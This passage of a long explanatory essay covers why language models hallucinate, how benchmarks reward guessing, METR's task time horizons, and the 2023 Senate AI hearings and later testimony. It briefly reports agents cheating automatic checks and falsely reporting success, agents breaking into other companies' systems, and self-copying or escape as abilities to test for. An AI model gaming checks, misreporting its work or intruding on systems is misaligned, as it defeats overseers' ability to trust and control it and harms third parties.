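The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in the text. Pre-training pushes it towards zero, because a model with badly set probabilities could lower its loss by adjusting them. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text so badly that $\delta$ is large and the floor on errors disappears. The result therefore applies to base models and need not hold after post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise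 said "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

### Tests that reward guessing

Companies train their models to hallucinate less, but they also want high test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

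They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If it is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The penalties in the table are hypothetical, since neither model was told of any.

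| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

The older model scores higher on the usual measure but makes almost three times as many errors. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader who objected that more than half of the newer model's responses would be "I don't know" and that "Nobody would use something that did that". The share would be much lower on ordinary questions, but companies still have a commercial reason to let their models guess.

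Telling models the penalty for wrong answers helps only partly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how they would be scored. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the scoring was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for an error, all four scored lower than a model that never answers.

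Every model scored higher at every stated penalty when it answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. The same method lowers accuracy on the ordinary test, so a company that wants to lead the rankings has little reason to use it. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which benefits from attributing errors to the tests rather than the technology. The experiment does support them on one point, because it shows that models have usable information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

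OpenAI's later models still guess. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got a record 57% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions that a model didn't get right, which here were 43% of the total. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on somewhat under 39% of all the questions and declined to answer only a few. The questions are hard and models answer them without a search engine, so the hallucination rate reflects a model's tendency to guess more than how often it makes errors in everyday use.

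### A proof that every model is wrong somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove something more general. Number all possible language models, including every stage of their training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. Then define the true answers $f$ so that

$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

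Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one question. In a variation, the true answer to question n differs from the answers given by models 0 through n, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but they choose the true answers to contradict the models, and real facts such as the boiling point of water aren't chosen that way. They acknowledge that their method offers little insight into probabilities, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that with enough good training data, the chance of meeting a question the model gets wrong can be tiny. The proof also covers any program that learns the truth only from examples, so a world model like LeCun's would have the same limitation. It doesn't cover a language model that also gets information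 from a search engine or calculator, and a model can avoid the errors by declining to answer.

Xu and colleagues also list problems that take too long for any current model, such as writing out every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. For $n = 50$ there are about $10^{15}$ strings, which is too many for a person to write out either.

A proof that language models must make some errors does not establish how often they will make them. Kalai and Santosh Vempala noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which gives every string some probability will obviously produce a false one sometimes, so they tried to quantify the rate.

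### One per cent per step

LeCun's argument does concern the rate. According to PPC Land, one of his seminar slides supposes that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If $e$, the chance of an error at each step, is 1%, an answer stays correct through 100 steps 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. In posts collected on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can make $e$ smaller but said it can't eliminate the problem. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), an essay on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra and considers whether real systems meet the argument's two assumptions.

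One assumption, stated on the slide, is that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called this a strong assumption in an interview. Real errors cluster. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it wrongly answered 2 or 3 every time, so the error wasn't random. Clustering changes the result a great deal. If a model makes an error at 1% of steps on average, but all the errors fall in the tenth of its tasks that it doesn't understand, it completes the other nine tenths, however long they are.

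The other assumption is that the model can't recover from an error. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), from the same website as the Stanford essay, says that in LeCun's picture the model "never gets to revise". Reasoning models revise constantly, and can correct a wrong token in their chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably finds one D. An agent that writes code can also run it, read the error message and try again. The table still assumes a 1% error rate and independent errors, but now the system catches some of its mistakes.

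| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun's formula still applies to errors that nobody catches, so it gives reason to expect longer tasks to be harder, but it sets no limit on how long those tasks can be. The rate at which real systems are improving has to be measured.

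### What METR's time horizons show about failure

METR has the most useful data on this. It gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length $t$. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. These two figures imply a $k$ of about 0.58.

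LeCun's formula amounts to a constant failure rate per minute of work. That would put the 80% horizon at $289 \times \log 0.8 / \log 0.5$, or about 93 minutes. The table compares the two curves. Its success rates for 5 minutes and 24 hours are calculated from the curves, not measured by METR.

| Length of task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
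| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 did better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than it would have with a constant failure rate, probably because length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. These results count against LeCun's argument, but they also mean that employers can't assume a model will be reliable on short jobs.

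An 80% success rate is far too low for many uses, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a task length of about seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve is unreliable at such high success rates.

METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes is about 3.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If both grow at the same pace, as METR's data suggest, the best models reach 80% success on a given kind of task between 10 and 22 months after they reach 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes the growth mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt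 to mistakes". LeCun's formula leaves out this ability to recover from mistakes. Marcus now grants that "There is an argument that things are improving", but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of just over 3 hours. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thinks take 8 hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Even for Opus 4.5, the uncertainty range on the newer set of tasks ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

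Models also sometimes cheat, passing an automatic check without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such runs and rescore them. Cheating is more serious in an office than in a test, because a false report of success may go unnoticed. In 2026 some agents went as far as breaking into other companies' systems.

METR's tasks also have more complete instructions and a clearer measure of success than most work. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

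### How rare is rare enough

The scoring rule for hallucinations also works for deciding when to use a model unsupervised. If a good result is worth 1 and a bad one costs $L$, using the model pays only when its success rate is above

$$\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A model that succeeds 80% of the time is worth using as long as a failure does less than four times as much harm as a success does good. Listing ideas for a company party easily meets that condition. If a wrong payment costs 99 times what a correct one saves, the model needs a success rate above 99%, and at 999 times, it needs one above 99.9%.

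If checking a job takes a fifth as long as doing it, even a model that fails half the time saves work, because a person spends 20% of the original time checking and 50% redoing the failures. This helps explain why programmers, who can run their code, adopted these systems early. Errors matter most where checking takes as long as doing the job, or where the harm happens before anyone can check, as when an agent deletes files or gives a patient a dose.

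Some medical studies compare language models directly with people. In a study published in 2026, Google tested its medical chatbot AMIE with 100 real patients at an American academic medical centre before their urgent-care appointments. Doctors supervised every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and reviewers who didn't know who had written each list rated AMIE's about as highly as the doctors'. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical than AMIE's and cost less.

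A hundred patients are too few to show that serious errors are rare. If 3% of conversations with patients were dangerous, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a hundred. At that rate, a hospital that held 100,000 conversations a year would have about 3,000 dangerous ones. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a dangerous one.

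Models can also make people more reliable. In 2025, OpenAI and the Kenyan company Penda Health reported on nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians used a tool based on GPT-4o that flagged possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI was again studying its own product, but the result is plausible, because the tool can help even if it catches only some errors, and clinicians can ignore bad warnings.

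Equal error rates wouldn't make a model and a doctor equally safe. Doctors have different blind spots, so a second opinion often catches a mistake. If thousands of clinics used the same model, it would fail in all of them on any kind of case it always gets wrong, and asking it again wouldn't help.

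## The Senate hearing of May 2023: Marcus, OpenAI and IBM

Marcus presented the argument about reliability to the United States Senate on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and two months after it released GPT-4. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the hearing as chair of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He worked closely with the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. Marcus testified alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

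Blumenthal wanted to avoid a repeat of social media, where he said Congress had failed to act in time and children had suffered as a result, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The hearing was the first in a series he planned, "intended to write the rules of AI". He opened it with a recording of a speech that ChatGPT had written and a voice-cloning program had read in his voice, then asked what would have happened if the speech had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender.

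### What Marcus told the senators

Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces the written statements of all three witnesses. Marcus's begins with a fake news story about aliens who secretly control the Senate to manipulate the price of oil. GPT-4 wrote the story at his request and made up a Yale professor to quote. Marcus then turns to risks from "the inherent unreliability of current systems". One chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that didn't exist. Another seems to have played a part in a suicide. A third, which millions of children could use, coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so she could go away with a 31-year-old man.

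These cases don't all have the same cause. The false accusation is a hallucination. The alien story isn't an error, because GPT-4 did what Marcus asked, and a more accurate model could write a more convincing one. Individual cases also can't show how common such failures are.

Marcus does not argue in his statement that scaling will fail. He left that argument to an appendix of links, where "Technical Limits on Current AI" is one of about ten headings. Under it he lists some newsletter essays, *Rebooting AI* (his 2019 book with Ernest Davis), and a complaint that the Google and Microsoft chatbots couldn't learn the rules of chess. This was a sensible choice for the hearing, because a senator who expected GPT-6 to be brilliant could still want the version already on sale to be tested.

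Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should give models something like nutrition labels. Marcus was in favour, but warned that nobody can interpret a model's test score without knowing what it was trained on. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 medical questions correctly. If 80 of the 100 were in its training text and it got all of those right, it answered only 10 of the 20 new questions correctly, and a patient with an unusual illness should expect accuracy closer to 50% than 90%. Marcus's demand that companies disclose their training data therefore follows from his views on generalisation.

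Marcus also told Senator Mazie Hirono that developers collect examples of harmful requests and have the system check whether a new request resembles them, according to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023). He thought this approach was too narrow and said that a system that really understood harm might need new technology.

Marcus said of AGI, "We're not that close", and suggested "maybe let's say it's 50 years". He gave that figure while explaining that AGI would eventually replace a large share of human jobs, so it was more an illustration than a forecast. When Blumenthal asked later that morning about AI that improves itself, Marcus said that much more of this could come in two years or in 20. He was clearly unsure about the dates, and none of his proposals depended on them.

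### Paying for a different kind of AI

Marcus linked his critique to policy most directly four weeks later, in his written *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), dated 13 June. He said he couldn't immediately see a way to guarantee teenagers' safety with chatbots. He thought a system that could reason about human values might be more trustworthy, but that it was a long way off and that generative AI was "not a good substrate" for it. He therefore asked for public research money for systems that could reason about values "rather than simply regurgitating statistics with little comprehension". This request comes first in his list of recommendations, ahead of any new agency.

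This recommendation also depends more than the others on Marcus being right about the technology. Outside review of new products makes sense whether or not language models can learn to reason about values, but the case for funding alternatives is much stronger if they can't. A government that thought Marcus was probably wrong might still fund some of this work as insurance. But he named no sum and supported his claim only with his "expert opinion", so the senators had little to help them decide how much to spend.

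In the same answers, Marcus proposed a grace period of perhaps three years, after which "pure black box" systems would lose legal access to copyrighted material unless they could identify the sources of what they produced and pay the creators. Language models generally can't identify these sources, because they blend what they learn from millions of documents into the same parameters. Companies would have had to change the design or do without copyrighted text. Marcus offered the proposal as a way to compensate artists, but it would have put far more pressure on the companies than a research grant to somebody else.

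### Altman on accuracy and licences

Altman conceded much of the point about errors, accepting in his written statement that the most likely words can be wrong. But he said the models were becoming more accurate, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. That figure is relative, so it could mean a rise from 50% to 70%, or from 30% to 42%. Neither he nor Marcus told the hearing how often GPT-4 got a fact wrong.

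He also said that users were good at knowing when to check an answer, though he worried that they would grow less careful as models improved. Less careful checking could cancel out the gain in accuracy. For example, if a model is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of the errors, 2% of the answers mislead somebody. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time but its users catch only half the errors, the share rises to 2.5%.

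Altman believed that the benefits of OpenAI's products "vastly outweigh the risks", whereas Marcus said nobody yet knew. Altman wanted the government to consider licences and compulsory testing for models above "a threshold of capabilities". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked him how a law would define that threshold. Altman said the easiest way would be to set an amount of computing power, which would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to list dangerous abilities, such as changing people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

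Altman told Hirono that the licences were not meant for what models could already do. In June, he repeated in *Questions for the Record* that he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models (Altman, 2023). OpenAI was therefore asking for the strictest regulation it proposed to start with products it hadn't yet made. This suited the company, but it also fitted his stated fears.

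The senators had some trouble finding out what Altman's worst fear was. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that he still hadn't said what it was. Altman answered that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not repeat the remark about humanity's existence. Marcus later said that Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting next to him.

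### IBM and the wrench

Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", by which IBM means rules for particular uses of AI instead of rules for the technology. Her written statement compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The safety rules for desks and aeroplanes don't depend much on the wrench. She wanted Congress to define the riskiest uses, such as credit decisions and police work, and apply the strictest rules to those. Companies would have to test such systems for bias and publicly vouch for the results, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine.

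Montgomery's approach works well when a company decides what its AI is for. A bank that uses a model to approve loans, for example, knows that it is making credit decisions. The approach is weaker for general chatbots because, as Hirono pointed out, a person can ask the same chatbot for a joke or for help with election fraud. The developer doesn't choose the use, and may not learn of it until afterwards. Under Montgomery's approach, the fraud can still be punished, but the developer has few duties before release beyond disclosing how the chatbot works and what data it was trained on.

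IBM had an interest too. It sells AI mainly to other businesses, and its plan would require firms that use a high-risk system to keep monitoring and retesting it, so much of the work would fall on IBM's customers.

| | Marcus | Altman | Montgomery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of danger | Unreliable systems in the hands of huge numbers of people, and companies that set their own rules | Increasingly powerful models, and already their power to persuade voters | Particular uses, such as credit, hiring and policing |
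| Time scale | Now, with AGI perhaps 50 years away | Partly now, but mostly later, at a date he couldn't give | Now |
| Remedy | Review before wide release, power to recall products, research on other kinds of AI | Licences and safety tests above a threshold of capabilities | Strict rules for risky uses, disclosure, impact assessments |
| Who should check | Independent scientists and a new national agency, and eventually an international body | A new agency and independent auditors | The companies themselves and existing regulators |

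### Senator Kennedy asks for specifics

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI but might regulate it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everybody. He then asked for two or three rules in plain English. Montgomery talked about transparency until Kennedy pressed her for something more definite.

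Marcus proposed three measures. The first was a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts before a company can sell a new drug. "If you're gonna introduce something to a hundred million people," he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." Kennedy wasn't sure he agreed. Marcus also asked for a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and for research money to make models more trustworthy, instead of "just funding models to be bigger, which is the popular thing to do".

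He criticised scaling directly only one other time, when he explained to Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey why he had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He said he wanted more work on safety and less on "making a bigger version of something we already know to be unreliable". Both times he was talking about how people should spend their money and effort, and he didn't say what a bigger model would fail to do.

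Altman also proposed three rules to Kennedy. A new agency would license the most capable systems and could withdraw the licence. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. Independent auditors, as well as the company or the agency, would check the results. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run such a scheme, Altman replied that he loved his current job.

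One difficulty with the comparison to drugs, which nobody raised in that exchange, is that a chatbot has no particular disease to treat. *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, a draft report by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, explains that the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a particular disease. The agency and the manufacturer agree beforehand on what the trial must measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks. A reviewer of a chatbot would have to choose which of its thousands of uses to test and what would count as success in each.

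Marcus's written answers partly deal with this. The company would have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the product is safe enough, and show that it had thought of the important uses. Outside experts could demand more data before accepting the case. Small research releases would need little more than registration.

He also suggested releasing a product to a million or ten million people before a hundred million. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with a million users has a 63% chance of harming at least one person, and a trial with ten million would almost certainly harm several. A release to a hundred million would harm about a hundred. Trials only reveal the harm if somebody notices it and traces it to the chatbot, which is why he wanted monitoring as well as review.

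### Where Marcus and Altman agreed

Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't remember companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. It was at least as unusual for Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Marcus, one of his best-known critics, to ask for such similar things. Both wanted a new national agency, independent testing before release, new rules on who pays when AI causes harm, and some form of international oversight. Marcus's model for this oversight was CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Altman's was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. These organizations do quite different work, but neither man had a detailed plan, and Marcus said the diplomacy was above his pay grade.

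Their national schemes differed more than the friendly tone implied, because Marcus cared mainly about how many people would use a system and Altman about what it could do. Marcus's review would hold back a mediocre chatbot for 200 million schoolchildren until outsiders had examined it, but might require little more than registration for a model that could design a virus if its developer lent it to only 500 scientists. Altman's licence would cover the virus-designing model but not the chatbot, so a legislator worried about both would need both schemes.

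Marcus and Altman even meant different things by "licence". In June, Marcus called for licensing all deployed generative AI systems, so that victims could trace harm to a company. Altman wanted to exempt smaller models, start-ups and open-source developers from the strictest rules he proposed.

They also came close to agreeing on the pause. Marcus said he had supported the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he wanted to stop mass release without a good safety case, not research. Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought the decision to stop should depend on safety standards, not a set period of time. Montgomery, Blumenthal and Booker opposed a pause or thought it unrealistic.

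### Whether licences would protect the leaders

Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said it could slow America down while China caught up, and burden small firms with rules that only a company like his could afford to follow. Marcus said he fully agreed, and added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. He said the public would see regulation happening, but its main effect would be that "we just keep out the little players".

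The worry is that the fixed costs of a licence would weigh more heavily on smaller firms. If a licence cost $10 million in testing and legal work, a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would lose half its money. Altman's threshold would spare the start-up as long as its models stayed well behind the leaders'. To compete with OpenAI, it would have to cross the threshold and pay the same bill with far less money. In his June answers, Altman still listed the burden on smaller firms among the open questions.

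Sam Altman of OpenAI told Senator Cory Booker that one advantage of having few companies at the frontier was that the government would have fewer to watch. This is true, but the argument also suits OpenAI, which is one of those companies. Marcus was more worried that a handful of firms could influence what everybody believes, through models trained on data that outsiders could not inspect.

Hawley doubted that an agency would help, because in his experience industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked Altman, who said he thought people already could. Relying on lawsuits would let a start-up begin without anyone's permission. Marcus didn't want to rule lawsuits out, but said that a case can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance when somebody produces false stories by the billion. When Hawley asked whether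 he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did.

Blumenthal said the companies would "run circles" around ten new agencies if those agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. The AI Now Institute's draft suggests how much a serious regulator costs. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which did much of the existing work on AI, had $430 million in 2023 for all its work. The FDA's funding also carries risks, because drug companies have paid part of its costs through fees since 1992. The institute warns that FDA-style reviews of AI could turn into box-ticking and give companies an opportunity to capture the regulator.

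These objections are strongest against a licence to develop a model, which can stop a competitor before it starts. They are weaker against a review that begins only when a product is about to reach tens of millions of people, because a small company wouldn't face the review until it had customers, and by then it could probably find the money.

### What Congress did next

The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Welch, Booker and the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. But the Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported the same day that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules from Congress.

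Within days of the hearing, Welch and Michael Bennet of Colorado reintroduced a bill to create a commission to oversee digital platforms. In June, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't protect generative AI. Neither bill had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Hawley and Blumenthal also published a framework for broader legislation in September 2023. It called for an independent body to license both advanced general-purpose models and systems for risky uses such as facial recognition. Its example of an advanced model was GPT-4, which Altman's plan would not have covered. Congress didn't enact the framework either.

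## How the same doubt led critics to opposite policies

Marcus asked the Senate for safety reviews before wide release because he thought language models were unreliable. Over the next five months, three other scientists who doubted these models testified in Congress and asked for quite different policies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023. LeCun, then at Meta, spoke to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September, and Bender spoke to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee on 18 October. Narayanan and Kapoor set out another position in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025).

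A doubt about the technology supports a particular law only when combined with an assumption about where harm comes from or how much time there is to act. These critics differ most in that assumption.

| | Doubt about the technology | Further assumption | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bender | Language models don't understand what they produce | Harm comes from the choices of the people who build and use them | Disclosure, accountability and redress for present harms |
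| LeCun | They reason and plan badly, and human-level AI is perhaps a decade or two away | Open development makes AI safer and stops a few firms from controlling it | Rules for products and common standards, but no ban on open models |
| Russell | They are opaque and probably only one piece of general intelligence | Somebody may find the other pieces soon, and nobody knows how to control the result | Proof of safety before release, licences, a new agency |
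| Narayanan and Kapoor | Better models turn into dependable use only slowly | Society has time to adapt, and drastic measures have dangers of their own | Resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it |

### Bender on understanding and distraction

Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and asks legislators to talk about automation instead, so that they consider who is automating what and who gets hurt. She compares ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers such as "Signs point to yes". People soon learn to ask the toy only yes-or-no questions, so they are the ones making sense of its answers.

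She wants people to know when they are reading machine-generated text and when an automated system has helped make a decision about them. She also wants companies to document their training data and how well their systems work. In her view, a person or organisation should be accountable for every output, and people harmed by a system should be able to challenge it. She also calls for public funding for humanities and social science research on these effects.

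Almost none of this depends on whether she is right about understanding. If a program wrongly cuts off a disabled man's benefits, he needs an explanation and an appeal whether or not the program understands the word "disabled".

Bender's dismissal of larger dangers requires a further argument. She told the committee that talk of malevolent thinking machines is "a deflection and a distraction", because it blames the technology for human choices and draws attention away from real harms. She described the worry as one about AI becoming sentient and turning on people. But Russell had set sentience aside three months earlier, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. He worries about competence. A chess program can beat a person without understanding what losing is. To rule out Russell's danger, Bender would have to show that a lack of understanding limits what systems can do, and the octopus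 story has been a poor guide to those limits.

Calling one danger a "distraction" also implies that attention to it takes attention away from another. Russell's testimony is a counterexample, since he also asked for urgent rules on current problems, including labels for machine-made content and an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. Still, a committee has limited time for hearings, and a new licensing agency could use money that might have gone to enforcing existing discrimination law.

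### LeCun and Russell on what is missing

LeCun and Russell saw much the same shortcomings in language models. Russell thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. He listed three missing breakthroughs: a consistent internal model of the world, a way of learning that builds on earlier discoveries, and planning over long periods. He gave LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves after centuries of accumulated physics, as an example of what language models could not achieve. LeCun told the senators that language models could not plan, only retrieve and adapt plans from their training, and that he was working on systems that could plan.

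LeCun and Russell drew on different histories to decide what policy should follow from their doubt. When Senator John Cornyn of Texas asked why AI had suddenly become so prominent, LeCun answered that researchers had repeatedly expected a new idea to produce human-level intelligence, and each time it hadn't. Russell told the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in a September 1933 speech dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Both stories are true, but a legislator can't tell from them whether AI will fall short again or advance suddenly.

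In the official transcript from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), LeCun is less opposed to regulation than people often remember. Asked whether the public should trust companies to test their own systems, he said that this was why regulations exist, and gave driving aids and medical image analysis as examples. He told Senator Ossoff that the law should not require open-source AI, but that "it should not be regulated out of existence". In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) also welcomes work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He did not ask the senators to exempt research from regulation.

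LeCun was much sharper in a later post, which the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces. He accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture their regulators. He said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, were helping those who lobbied for "a ban on open AI R&D", and he listed "Stuart" among the few academics who believed in doomsday scenarios. LeCun and Russell also took opposite sides on California's SB 1047 in 2024.

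LeCun's case for open models depends less on AI being weak than one might expect. He told Ossoff to imagine a future in which everyone uses AI assistants to reach the digital world, and those assistants hold all human knowledge. He thought it would be too dangerous for private companies to own them. This argument for openness gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so someone who expects AGI soon could accept it.

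Someone who thinks officials exaggerate AI's progress could also reject open release. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, advised the same committee against overhyping China's abilities. But he was not convinced that open release is best for powerful models, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can set rules for its use and block particular users.

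LeCun pointed out that developers had been releasing open language models for three years without the harm people feared. That record covers weaker models, and a company can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Meta, his employer, had also released Llama 2 that summer, so it had a direct interest in the debate.

Russell wanted AI companies to meet the standard that applies to aircraft and medicines, where the maker must show that the product is safe before selling it. He added that there are far more regulations for sandwiches than for AI. But he conceded that nobody could yet write a test that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence, so he proposed removing systems from the market for specific behaviour, such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers, giving guidance on biological weapons or defaming real people.

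Some AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so Russell's list of rules was well chosen. But if regulators had strictly applied the rule on defamation in 2023, they might have had to withdraw every general chatbot, because developers could not guarantee that a model would never invent an accusation. Russell accepted that consequence, writing "so be it" if a provider couldn't show that its system met the criteria.

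### Slow adoption as a reason for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require any particular limit on what language models can do. They distinguish between better methods, useful products built with them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption can lag far behind the first two. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in hospitals. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, both of which changed society a great deal.

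In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should prepare for many kinds of harm instead of betting on one forecast. They recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection, research on risks and stronger defences where attacks arrive. For example, a request for a model to write an email often doesn't reveal whether the email is meant as advertising or fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies, since this would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find flaws.

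Ding had made a related argument at LeCun's hearing. He said technologies with many uses take decades to raise productivity, and that the slow spread of advanced AI through the world's armed forces gave governments some time. But he expected sensible regulation to help adoption in the long run, because an unsafe product can spread quickly and then provoke a backlash. He also suggested letting outside researchers study models at several points during training, which would involve more access to a company's work than regulating only its finished products.

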